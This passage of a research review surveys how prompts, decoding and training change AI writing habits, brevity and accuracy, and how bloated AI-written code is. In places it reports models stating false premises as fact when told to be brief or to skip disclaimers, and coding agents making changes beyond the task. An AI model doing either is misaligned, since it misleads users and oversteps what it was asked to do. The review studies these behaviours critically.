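| Qwen3.5 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 56.5% | 54.3% | 59.4% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that their system beat the prompt. For someone who only has a prompt, the comparison with the original answers matters more. On both models, the prompted answers overlapped slightly less with the accepted answers than the originals did. This only hints that the model cut the wrong things, because the differences are small and an answer can be right without resembling the accepted one.

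### Asking for fewer stock phrases

Shortening prose doesn't necessarily make it less formulaic. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measures the share of a text's words that belong to clichés. If a model halves a text but cuts clichés at the same rate as everything else, that share stays the same. Users can instead name the specific habit they want the model to avoid, such as using clichés.

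One well-known habit is to deny one thing to assert something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." Boggia (2026) tested a one-line instruction to avoid it on three sizes of Anthropic's Claude in *Artificial Epanorthosis*. The models wrote 72 short texts in Italian, half of them with the instruction, and a program counted how often the construction appeared per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction |
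|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Promotion | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

The two larger models stopped using the construction, while the smallest used it about half as often as before. The drop for promotional texts could be due to chance. Human writers used the construction about 14 times per 10,000 words in speeches and 12 times in arguments, so the instruction brought the models roughly to a human level.

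Some use of this construction is appropriate, because people use it to correct real misunderstandings. In a separate English test, Boggia found that the models used it about twice as often as people did in speeches, but only a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. If the differences are real, a standing instruction against the construction would improve speeches but make casual answers even less like human ones.

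Boggia's measure of success also has a flaw. The instruction named much the same constructions that the program counted, so a model that switched to a similar one that it didn't count would appear to have dropped the habit. Such a switch is plausible. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on the same habit in academic writing, cites a website that tracks signs of AI prose and reports that recent models use contrasts such as "X rather than Y" more than before.

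A model can also use forbidden words far less often and still write in the style the list was meant to prevent. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion whose instructions told it to avoid poetic language and listed specific words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer in its messages than in text it wrote without the instruction, but some of the poetic style remained. The study covers one companion built on one model.

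Lists of words also date quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 words typical of AI writing in papers from a large human-computer interaction conference. By 2024, eleven of them were more than twice as frequent as in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those eleven had dropped below their original level, probably because newer models used them less often. The papers' denser word choice, which nobody was trying to hide, persisted.

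### When a banned name comes back as another

The most thorough test of such prompts concerns characters' names in fiction, where models are strikingly repetitive. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ characters, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is

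$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Without special instructions, this chance averaged 7.3%. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the favorites in all four languages.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The chance of a shared name rose in 13 of the 20 models and by about one percentage point on average, which could be random variation. Forbidding a model's 20 most frequent names almost stopped it from repeating them, but it began repeating new ones, such as Hemlock in Gemma's case.

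Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as displacement, like squeezing a balloon, but the list worked better than that suggests. In their own figures, the overall chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. A more serious problem was that the names became less believable. The share of characters in English stories whose first names appeared in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20%, and in German from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 got worse on both counts. It rarely named its characters until it received the list, and then it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

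Taking the final choice of names away from the model worked best. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, with a probability for each set. A separate program keeps a running count of names across all the stories and picks the most probable set in which every name is still rare. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were real. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as simply asking for a story.

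Readers barely noticed the new names. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the new names in six of the eight comparisons where they reached a decision, and found the original stories more creative in seven cases out of ten. Both results could be due to chance. Someone who reads a single story can't tell that its heroine shares her name with hundreds of others, so this repetition matters mainly to people who read a lot of AI fiction.

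### Changing how the model chooses words

Developers with access to a model's token probabilities can change decoding, the step in which a program uses those probabilities to pick each token. The crudest method is to ban certain tokens, but banning "catatonic" this way may block every word that starts with the token "cat".

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, offer a more careful method. Their program waits until a complete banned phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again:

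$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a near-total ban). A low setting still allows a banned word when it fits the context. Suppose a user asks for an essay about tapestry, "tapestry" is on the list, and $s = 0.2$. If the word's probability is 0.99, it drops to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005. The program discards any candidate with less than a tenth of the top probability, so it drops "mural" and still writes "tapestry".

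On Gemma 3 12B, a strict version of the method removed every phrase on lists of up to 8,000 without lowering a score for writing quality. Banning tokens outright with the longest list cut that score from 68 to 28 out of 100. The strict version is slower because the model repeatedly goes back over its output. It reduced output per second by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000, though few people would need lists that long.

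People who can't change a model's decoding can generate several drafts and choose among them. Boggia drew six Italian texts for each prompt and kept the one with the fewest "not X but Y" constructions, which reduced their frequency by about two-thirds. When the model was asked to rewrite its draft without these constructions, it removed them all. Both methods need extra calls to the model, and Boggia didn't measure whether the texts kept their meaning.

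### Training the habits out

Training can make the change permanent, but the choice of method matters a lot. Paech and colleagues turned their program's corrections into training examples. Each example stops just before a banned phrase and gives the token to avoid along with several good alternatives. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token, stops widening the gap once it is large enough, and penalizes changes to the rest of the vocabulary. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected text.

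| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Phrases on the list | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | Quality of long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

Boggia also had trouble with DPO. Training a small model on 570 pairs raised its use of "not X but Y" from 60.3 to 68.9 times per 10,000 words. Training the model directly on plainly written answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. That is well below the human rate, but when Boggia reduced the effect to three-quarters strength, the model used the construction in argumentative writing about as often as people do.

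Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the quality of FTPO's results. GPT-5 was poor at recognizing slop in the copy-editors' texts, so these scores are better evidence that the training didn't damage the model than that people would enjoy its prose more. FTPO also only partly avoided the problem with lists. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a Gemma model trained this way, the model avoided the names on its list but developed new favorites.

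## How brevity instructions change the accuracy of answers

Poddar and colleagues measured how much short answers overlapped with reference answers, which doesn't show whether brevity changed their accuracy. Two studies that marked answers as right or wrong seem to contradict each other, but both results depend heavily on which questions the researchers asked. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for short answers made most of the tested models worse at rejecting false claims, by 20 percentage points in the worst case. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that asking for short answers made large models 26 points more accurate.

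### Questions with a false premise

Phare, a set of safety tests from the AI testing company Giskard, includes a part on hallucination, which means presenting false content as true. Le Jeune and colleagues made 876 serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish from ironic forum posts and stories on satirical websites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the election. A sample wrong answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders, including a code name.

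The researchers put these questions to 17 models with either a neutral prompt or one that asked for brevity. They wrote four versions of each prompt so that the result wouldn't depend on a single wording. The neutral versions told the model to answer the user's questions or gave no instructions. The others asked for an answer "in a few words", for example, or "in a concise manner". Three AI judges then voted on whether each answer had presented the satire as fact.

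Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the brief prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear effect, although a drop of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

Each model gave about 446 answers to brief prompts and 430 to neutral ones. These add up to 876, so each question apparently came with only one kind of prompt, and one set of questions may have been harder than the other. But a large difference in difficulty would have affected the scores of all 17 models, and six scored about the same on both sets.

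Using AI judges adds some uncertainty. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) had several judges mark the same answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. A Llama judge passed 61% of one model's answers, while GPT-6 Astra passed 39%. When the model revised its own answers, its score rose 3.1 points according to the Llama judge but fell 3.9 according to GPT-6 Astra. They disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the original answer. Phare also compares shorter answers with longer ones, so different judges might have found a larger or smaller effect.

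### Does a correction need more room?

Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) argues that a model needs space to rebut a false premise, because it has to point out the premise, explain the error and give the correct information. If it doesn't have room for this, it must either make up a short answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

Phare's scoring didn't require that much, though. An answer passed if the model merely said it wasn't aware of the event, so the five words "There is no such plan" should have been enough. The brief prompts may have discouraged corrections for some other reason, perhaps by suggesting that the user wanted only a plain fact.

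Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a better test on newer models in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a false premise, such as one to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity. (He won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect.) They sent each request alone and then with one added instruction. They told an AI judge what the error in each request was, and it counted how often the model repeated the false claim as fact without hedging.

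| Model | Request alone | Brevity request added | Length limit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 11.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.8% | 4.0% | 10.8% |

The Phare effect was still present in early 2026, but it varied widely by model and instruction. A general request for brevity did little harm except to DeepSeek. A length limit, such as 50 or 100 words, did more harm, but neither kind of instruction affected Claude or Qwen.

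Some of the increase came from answers that lost their hedges. With a length limit, the share of Gemini's answers that accepted the false claim but expressed some doubt fell from 8.7% to 3.0%, which removed some of the signs that might have alerted a reader to the error. The limit also raised the total share of answers that accepted the claim, hedged or not, from 10% to 21%.

Chen and colleagues then added a phrase discouraging extra commentary to every request and varied the limit. If lack of space were the problem, a generous limit should have solved it.

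| Length limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 500 words | 29.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 words | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| None | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

A correction fits easily into 3,000 words, yet Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more false claims with that limit than with 50 words. GPT-5.1 fits Giskard's explanation better, since its error rate was almost the same at 3,000 words as with no limit. The figures for the longest limits are less reliable than the others, partly because the models could write at most 2,048 tokens, which is too few for 3,000 words. The judge may also have missed corrections that came late in a response, since in another part of the study it saw only the first 1,500 characters of each one.

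Chen and colleagues think that instructions about the form of the answer distract the model from the false claim. They examined how Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, internally processed 134 false premises that it had corrected when asked directly but accepted as part of a larger task. The model gave the false words about the same probability in both cases, which suggests that it detected the error each time. But in the early stages of processing, it gave the false claim only about 60% as much attention when the request included the task. This evidence is only suggestive, and the larger models in the tables may work differently.

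Giskard's follow-up doesn't settle whether newer models still become less accurate when told to be brief. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, added models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found none of the newest flagship models significantly more factual than its predecessor of 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at debunking a false claim when a user asked about it directly, but no better when the question assumed the claim was true. The announcement doesn't compare brief prompts with neutral ones, so the best evidence on that point is still the experiment by Chen and colleagues, though newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

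### A 26-point gain on 115 problems

Hakim tested 31 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. The small models did better than the large ones on 115 of the problems, or 7.7%. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because they wrote too much.

To test this, he ran three small and four large models on those 115 problems with three kinds of prompt. In the control prompt, he set no length limit. In the brief prompt, he asked for under 50 words on mathematics problems, at most 10 words on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. In the third prompt, he asked for only the answer.

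| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The prompt asking for brief answers cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. Hakim concludes that large models have abilities that ordinary prompts hide.

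He selected the problems because large models did badly on them, which makes this conclusion doubtful. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right with either of two prompts, and its mistakes with one are unrelated to its mistakes with the other. If a researcher keeps only the questions it missed with the first prompt, its score on them will rise from 0% to about 80% with the second, although neither prompt is better. Real mistakes overlap more, so the effect would be smaller, but almost any change of wording would probably improve the score somewhat. The same selection would also make the small models look slightly worse with a new prompt, as they did.

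Hakim also chose large models that showed the effect especially strongly. He acknowledges this and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

Even if the whole gain were real, it would be small overall. An improvement of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems would raise accuracy across all 1,485 by about 2 points if accuracy on the rest stayed the same. Hakim didn't test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where a loss of 2.2 points would cancel out the gain.

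### What else changed in the prompts

The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers, which probably explains some of the improvement. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt was the question followed by the word "Answer", with no instruction to give a letter. The brief prompt included that instruction. A program searched each response for a letter and marked the response wrong if it found none. A large model could therefore give the right answer in words and be marked wrong with the control prompt, then give the same answer as a letter and be marked right with the brief one.

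The results for each benchmark fit this explanation. The three multiple-choice sets had the largest changes.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science, multiple choice | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
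| MMLU-STEM | Science and technology, multiple choice | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

It is hard to believe that some of the largest models were so much worse than tiny ones at easy school science. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program had extracted the answer correctly from 98.5% of them. But the extraction errors could easily be concentrated in the 115 selected problems, because each one makes a large model look wrong. Checking the responses to those problems would have been more informative.

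On BoolQ, the control prompt already told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" prompt also asked why, so it invited a longer answer. Hakim suggests that brevity didn't help because the model has to combine information from several sentences. That may be true of reading questions in general, but this comparison can't show it. His figures also conflict. Hakim reports in the text that the gap grew by 0.8 points, but his table of statistical tests lists a significant improvement, with a range of 2 to 14 points.

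Hakim's error analysis also raises doubts about his explanation. He sorted 100 of the large models' failures by hand and classed 82% of those on BoolQ as over-reasoning, meaning the answers were long and wrong, compared with 43% on ARC-Easy. If over-reasoning were the main problem, brevity should have helped most on BoolQ, but it seems to have helped least there.

The experiment limited responses to 512 tokens. The median for the control prompt was 197, so most of the large models' responses must have fit. But if a long calculation reached the limit before its final number, it counted as wrong, and the brief prompt would have avoided this without improving the reasoning.

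The mathematics problems are the fairest comparison, because both prompts asked for a solution and neither mentioned letters. On these problems, the gap moved by about 21 points in the large models' favor. This is a promising result for short working, but it comes from 13 problems that Hakim had selected because the large models did poorly on them.

### Short reasoning and no reasoning

The answer-only prompt did worse than the brief one for both groups of models, by about 5 points for the large ones and 12 for the small ones, probably because some working is useful even when a lot of it isn't. The comparison is imperfect because the large models evidently didn't always follow the answer-only instruction. Their median response to it was 57 tokens, far more than a letter or a number needs.

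Sun also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. It raised the share of truthful and informative answers by 12 points on 200 of the questions about misconceptions, and raised accuracy on trivia questions from 75.6% to 81.2%. The model was Llama-3-8B, which doesn't reason at length unless asked. A brevity instruction that stops such a model from working through a question could lower its scores by several points.

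Concise reasoning prompts are meant to keep the useful part of the reasoning. Constrained chain-of-thought, an early version from 2024, sets a word limit on step-by-step reasoning. Hakim's brief prompt for mathematics similarly limits the model to the essential steps, in under 50 words.

Removing a limit doesn't always lead to longer reasoning. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) compares prompts that ask for at most three steps, about seven, about fifteen, or as many as the model likes. It excludes the unlimited prompt from its analysis of increasing length because that prompt didn't reliably produce more steps than the fifteen-step one. Researchers studying the effect of length therefore have to measure how much the model wrote as well as how much the prompt requested.

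Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length by default. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured how much of this reasoning Qwen3.5-9B needs by interrupting it after every 2,048 tokens and making it answer immediately. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning came after these forced answers had settled on the model's final answer, compared with 64% on a broader set.

Lorup then trained the model to reason more briefly. For each training problem, the model wrote four solutions, and he kept the two shortest correct ones as examples. He added a small number of examples in which the model had read its own four attempts and worked out the answer again. After two rounds, the trained model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 test problems and got 82.0% of them right, compared with 82.2% for the original. Most of the cuts were harmless, since 86% of the reasoning tokens removed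 came after the answer had stopped changing.

That comparison limited reasoning to about 32,000 tokens, which hid a loss of accuracy. On the 1,276 hard problems, the original model reached the limit 213 times and Concise-9B only 93 times. When Lorup let both continue to about 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the hard problems than the original, though the uncertainty is large, with a range of 1 to 49. Most of the loss was in competition mathematics, where it solved 15 fewer out of 279. A test with a tight output limit can make brevity look less harmful to accuracy than it is.

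Stopping the original model early worked less well than training it. With hindsight, Lorup could have cut off each piece of reasoning once its answer had settled, saving more than half the tokens without changing any answers. But nobody knows in advance when an answer will settle. A rule that stopped the model after three matching forced answers in a row lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points, because the model sometimes corrected itself later.

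This evidence comes from training, and a prompt that asks for shorter reasoning may not remove the same parts. The savings also depend on the model. The same training shortened the output of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another developer, by only 1% to 4%.

### When a shorter answer is safe

The Phare and Hakim results are easier to compare as changes in overall accuracy. If one question in 20 contained a false premise, a 20-point drop on those questions would lower overall accuracy by 1 point. Hakim's gain is at most 2 points, under generous assumptions. The average effect of a brevity instruction on a general chatbot could therefore be small in either direction. It could be much larger for a service whose users often repeat rumors, such as one that answers questions about vaccines.

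The exact wording of a brevity instruction matters a lot when a request contains a false premise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a phrase discouraging extra commentary raised the rate of unhedged errors by 10 points on average, slightly more than a length limit did. Combining the two kinds of instruction is riskier. When told to state the claim as fact without caveats in at most 50 words, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97% of the false premises and GPT-5.1 accepted 90%. Asking for "no disclaimers", as people tired of padding may well do, harms accuracy far more than asking for a short answer.

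Telling the model to check for errors worked poorly on the two small models that Chen and colleagues tried. They added an instruction to flag any factual errors before starting the task, and tested it on the 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had accepted. Qwen then corrected about 20% of these premises. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 37% of them, no better than its 40% without the instruction. Larger models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

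For a self-contained calculation, asking for brief working is probably safer than asking for the answer alone. Concise-9B's accuracy losses in competition mathematics suggest that very hard problems are an exception. There is little evidence about questions that require combining information from a long passage, because Hakim's BoolQ comparison didn't really test brevity.

Users of reasoning models can often avoid choosing between brevity and accuracy by shortening only the final answer, which leaves the model free to do all the working it needs. OpenAI allows this through separate settings for verbosity and reasoning effort. The approach is better at preventing calculation errors than at ensuring that readers are told about a false premise, since the model may notice the error while reasoning and then leave the correction out of its short reply.

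## How bloated generated code is

Tests can show whether a program works but not how long it should be, so researchers judge whether AI-written code is bloated by comparing it with human code or counting signs of problems. Their results depend a good deal on which signs they count.

### What the common measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The length of a program or a change | Whether the program needs those lines |
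| Duplication | The share of lines in repeated blocks | Short copies, and different code that does the same job |
| Cyclomatic complexity | The independent paths through a function | How deeply the branches are nested |
| Cognitive complexity | Branches, with extra weight for nested ones | Misleading names and needless functions |
| Analyzer findings | Places where code breaks a static analyzer's rules | Faults that no rule covers |

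A function without branches has one path and a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and each "if" adds 1. Three ifs give a score of 4, whether they are in a row or nested. Cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is to follow, adds 1 for each "if" and another 1 for every level of nesting around it. Three ifs in a row score 3, but three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both measures also count guards, which check an input or a state before the program acts on it, so a program with these checks can score worse than one without them.

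Tools can define duplication narrowly. SonarQube, a widely used static analyzer, usually counts a block as duplicated only if it repeats at least 10 statements or 100 tokens in a row. If an agent writes the same five-line check in thirty places, SonarQube may report no duplication.

Longer programs tend to have more analyzer findings, so researchers often use issue density, the number of findings per thousand lines:

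$$\text{issue density} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{\text{findings}}{\text{lines of code}}$$

Suppose a program has 20 findings in 1,000 lines, and asking for less code produces a version with 15 findings in 600 lines. The number of findings falls by a quarter, but the density rises from 20 to 25 per 1,000 lines. If the new version is simply the old one with 400 lines deleted, the deleted lines contained 5 findings, or 12.5 per 1,000. Deleting them raised the density because they had fewer findings per line than the program as a whole, even though the remaining code did not change.

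Density can also make padding look like an improvement. Adding 400 faultless lines to the short version would cut its density from 25 to 15 without fixing anything. A study needs to report both figures, because either one alone can mislead.

### Ten projects built with an agent

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to build ten web, mobile and utility applications. One researcher directed the agent feature by feature and tested the results, but wrote no code. The projects totaled 169,646 lines and met 91% of their requirements on average.

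The researchers then ran two analyzers on the code. CodeScene reported 1,305 design issues and SonarQube reported 4,805. A manual check showed that 1,612 of SonarQube's findings were false alarms, such as warnings about underscores in class names, which WordPress recommends for its plugins. Of the remaining 3,193, only 133 overlapped with CodeScene's findings. The most common problems included duplicated code, long or complex functions and poor error handling.

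The remaining SonarQube findings amount to 18.8 per thousand lines, but Kashif and colleagues had no human versions of the same applications to compare them with. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) measured 10.8, 27.5 and 49.5 findings per thousand lines in three open-source projects before cleaning them up. The comparison is rough because the languages and SonarQube settings differed, and nobody removed false alarms from the open-source figures. With its own false alarms included, the Cursor code had 28.3 findings per thousand lines, which is also within the open-source range.

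### Generated code next to human code

When a model fixes a bug in an existing project, its patch (the set of edits it submits) can be longer than the one a human wrote for the same bug. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that model-written patches have been growing. It used two AI judges to find out why some successful patches were longer than the human fix:

| Cause | Share of the longer patches |
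|---|---|
| Wordy code, such as needless intermediate variables | About 60% |
| Changes beyond the task | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% |
| Over-engineered solutions | About 10% |

A patch could have several causes for its extra length. The judges saw only patches longer than the human version, so these shares don't show how often models write too much. Some of the extra checks may have been useful.

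Results for small, self-contained programs are more mixed. Kadam cites a comparison in which models wrote code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Santa Molison and colleagues in which AI-written solutions had fewer SonarQube issues than human ones and would take less time to fix. Zhu and colleagues object that these totals count trivial matters, such as inconsistent spacing, together with real structural faults.

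*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports significantly more code smells, or signs of poor design, per solution in generated code than in human code, and that smells generally increased with the difficulty of the task. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), a vendor's study of Java programs, found that dead, unused or redundant code made up between 15% and 43% of the smells, depending on the model. A model with a high percentage may still have written little dead code if it produced few smells overall.

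The size of the task may explain some of the disagreement. A short contest problem leaves little room for dead code or duplication. In a large project, a model can duplicate an existing function because it failed to find it, or edit files it wasn't asked to change. One developer estimates in *llms and almost good code* that the best models' code for easy tasks is about 10% more complicated than necessary, while Kadam cites a finding that agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 human-maintained projects. But these figures measure different things, and a fair test would vary only the size of the task.

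### What happened when projects adopted AI

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines how projects change after their developers start using AI, which comparing finished programs doesn't show. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in similar projects that hadn't, so that trends affecting both groups cancel out.

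They identified 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, using the Cursor configuration files that developers had saved with their code. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had similar histories and used the same programming languages but had no such files. Using only data from projects and months without Cursor, they fitted a model to predict what each project $i$ would have looked like in month $t$ if it had not adopted the tool:

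$$\hat{Y}_{it}(0) = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \Gamma' Z_{it}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the project's usual level, $\lambda_t$ is the effect of that month on all projects, and $\Gamma' Z_{it}$ adjusts for the project's size, age and activity. The estimated effect of Cursor is the average difference between the actual outcome $Y_{it}$ and this prediction. The outcomes are logarithms, so the estimate of 0.348 for complexity means an increase of $e^{0.348} - 1$, or 42%.

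In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) repeated the study for agents that write whole pull requests. They separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. In the table, "n.s." means "not statistically significant".

| Outcome | Adopted Cursor | Adopted an agent as first AI tool | Adopted an agent after an AI editor |
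|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Analyzer warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Duplicated lines | +7% (n.s.) | +8% (n.s.) | −1% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. These gains disappeared after two months, but warnings and code complexity stayed high. He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

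Much of the lasting increase seems to come from the projects getting bigger. When He and colleagues controlled more closely for growth in the code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. That is probably a better estimate of how much Cursor tangled the code, because their complexity measure is a total for the whole project and rises as developers add functions. (In their discussion, they twice give the average increase as 25% instead of 42%, without explaining why.)

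A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much code Cursor wrote. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where Cursor users made most of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases. The causal evidence is weaker for projects that moved from an AI editor to an agent. Their complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent-written pull request, so the agent can't account for all of the 43% increase. All of these projects adopted their tools in 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

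### Copied lines and reverted changes

Neither study found a clear increase in duplication, but GitClear, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, has reported one. According to Kadam's summary, GitClear's data show a rising share of copied and pasted code among changed lines. The share of moved lines, a sign of refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), has fallen.

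This is a vendor's own data, and a trend over time can't show that AI caused the change. The two results may also be compatible, because GitClear counts recently changed lines, while SonarQube's figure covers the whole codebase and leaves out short copies.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It studies 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and covers their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

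The larger pull requests weren't necessarily bloated, since more of them added features or fixed bugs. But counting reverts is a poor way to detect bloat, because developers usually revert a change when it breaks something, and duplicated or needlessly complicated code may work for years.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out problems that their measures don't capture, including harm to maintainability.

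### Do stronger models write more bloated code?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models write more bloated code as they become more capable. They asked five models to solve 90 programming contest problems in Python and counted the functions that exceeded an analyzer's length limit. They tried both a plain request and a structured prompt with coding rules and a template.

| Author of the code | Long methods, plain request | Long methods, structured prompt |
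|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Human programmers | 1 | – |

These counts are too small to show a trend, and they don't follow model capability closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's flagship, wrote fewer long methods than the smaller Qwen model when given the plain request.

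Failed programs complicate the comparison further. On problems that no model could solve, the larger models often wrote long functions meant to handle every special case, while the smaller ones wrote short, inadequate code. Being shorter doesn't make a wrong program better, so a fair comparison would include only programs that worked. The structured prompt also told the models to put the core logic inside a single method, which may explain why it didn't help.

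In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a system of several cooperating agents, to build applications from 20 descriptions of increasing detail. The number of lines of code correlated at 0.94 with the number of architectural smells, which are faults in how the parts of a program depend on one another. The researchers call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law". But they compared totals, and a longer program would have more smells even if the number of smells per line stayed the same. Every application also came from the same Qwen model, so this experiment can't show whether a model's capability affects the result.

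In Kadam's comparison of 13 current models, more capable models wrote more maintainable code. This doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues' result. Maintainability in Kadam's review covers naming, structure, complexity, smells, style and documentation, and a strong model could do well on most of these and still write twice as much code as the task needs. Kadam also cites a vendor's study that found no direct correlation between how often a model's programs passed their tests and how many issues the passing programs had.

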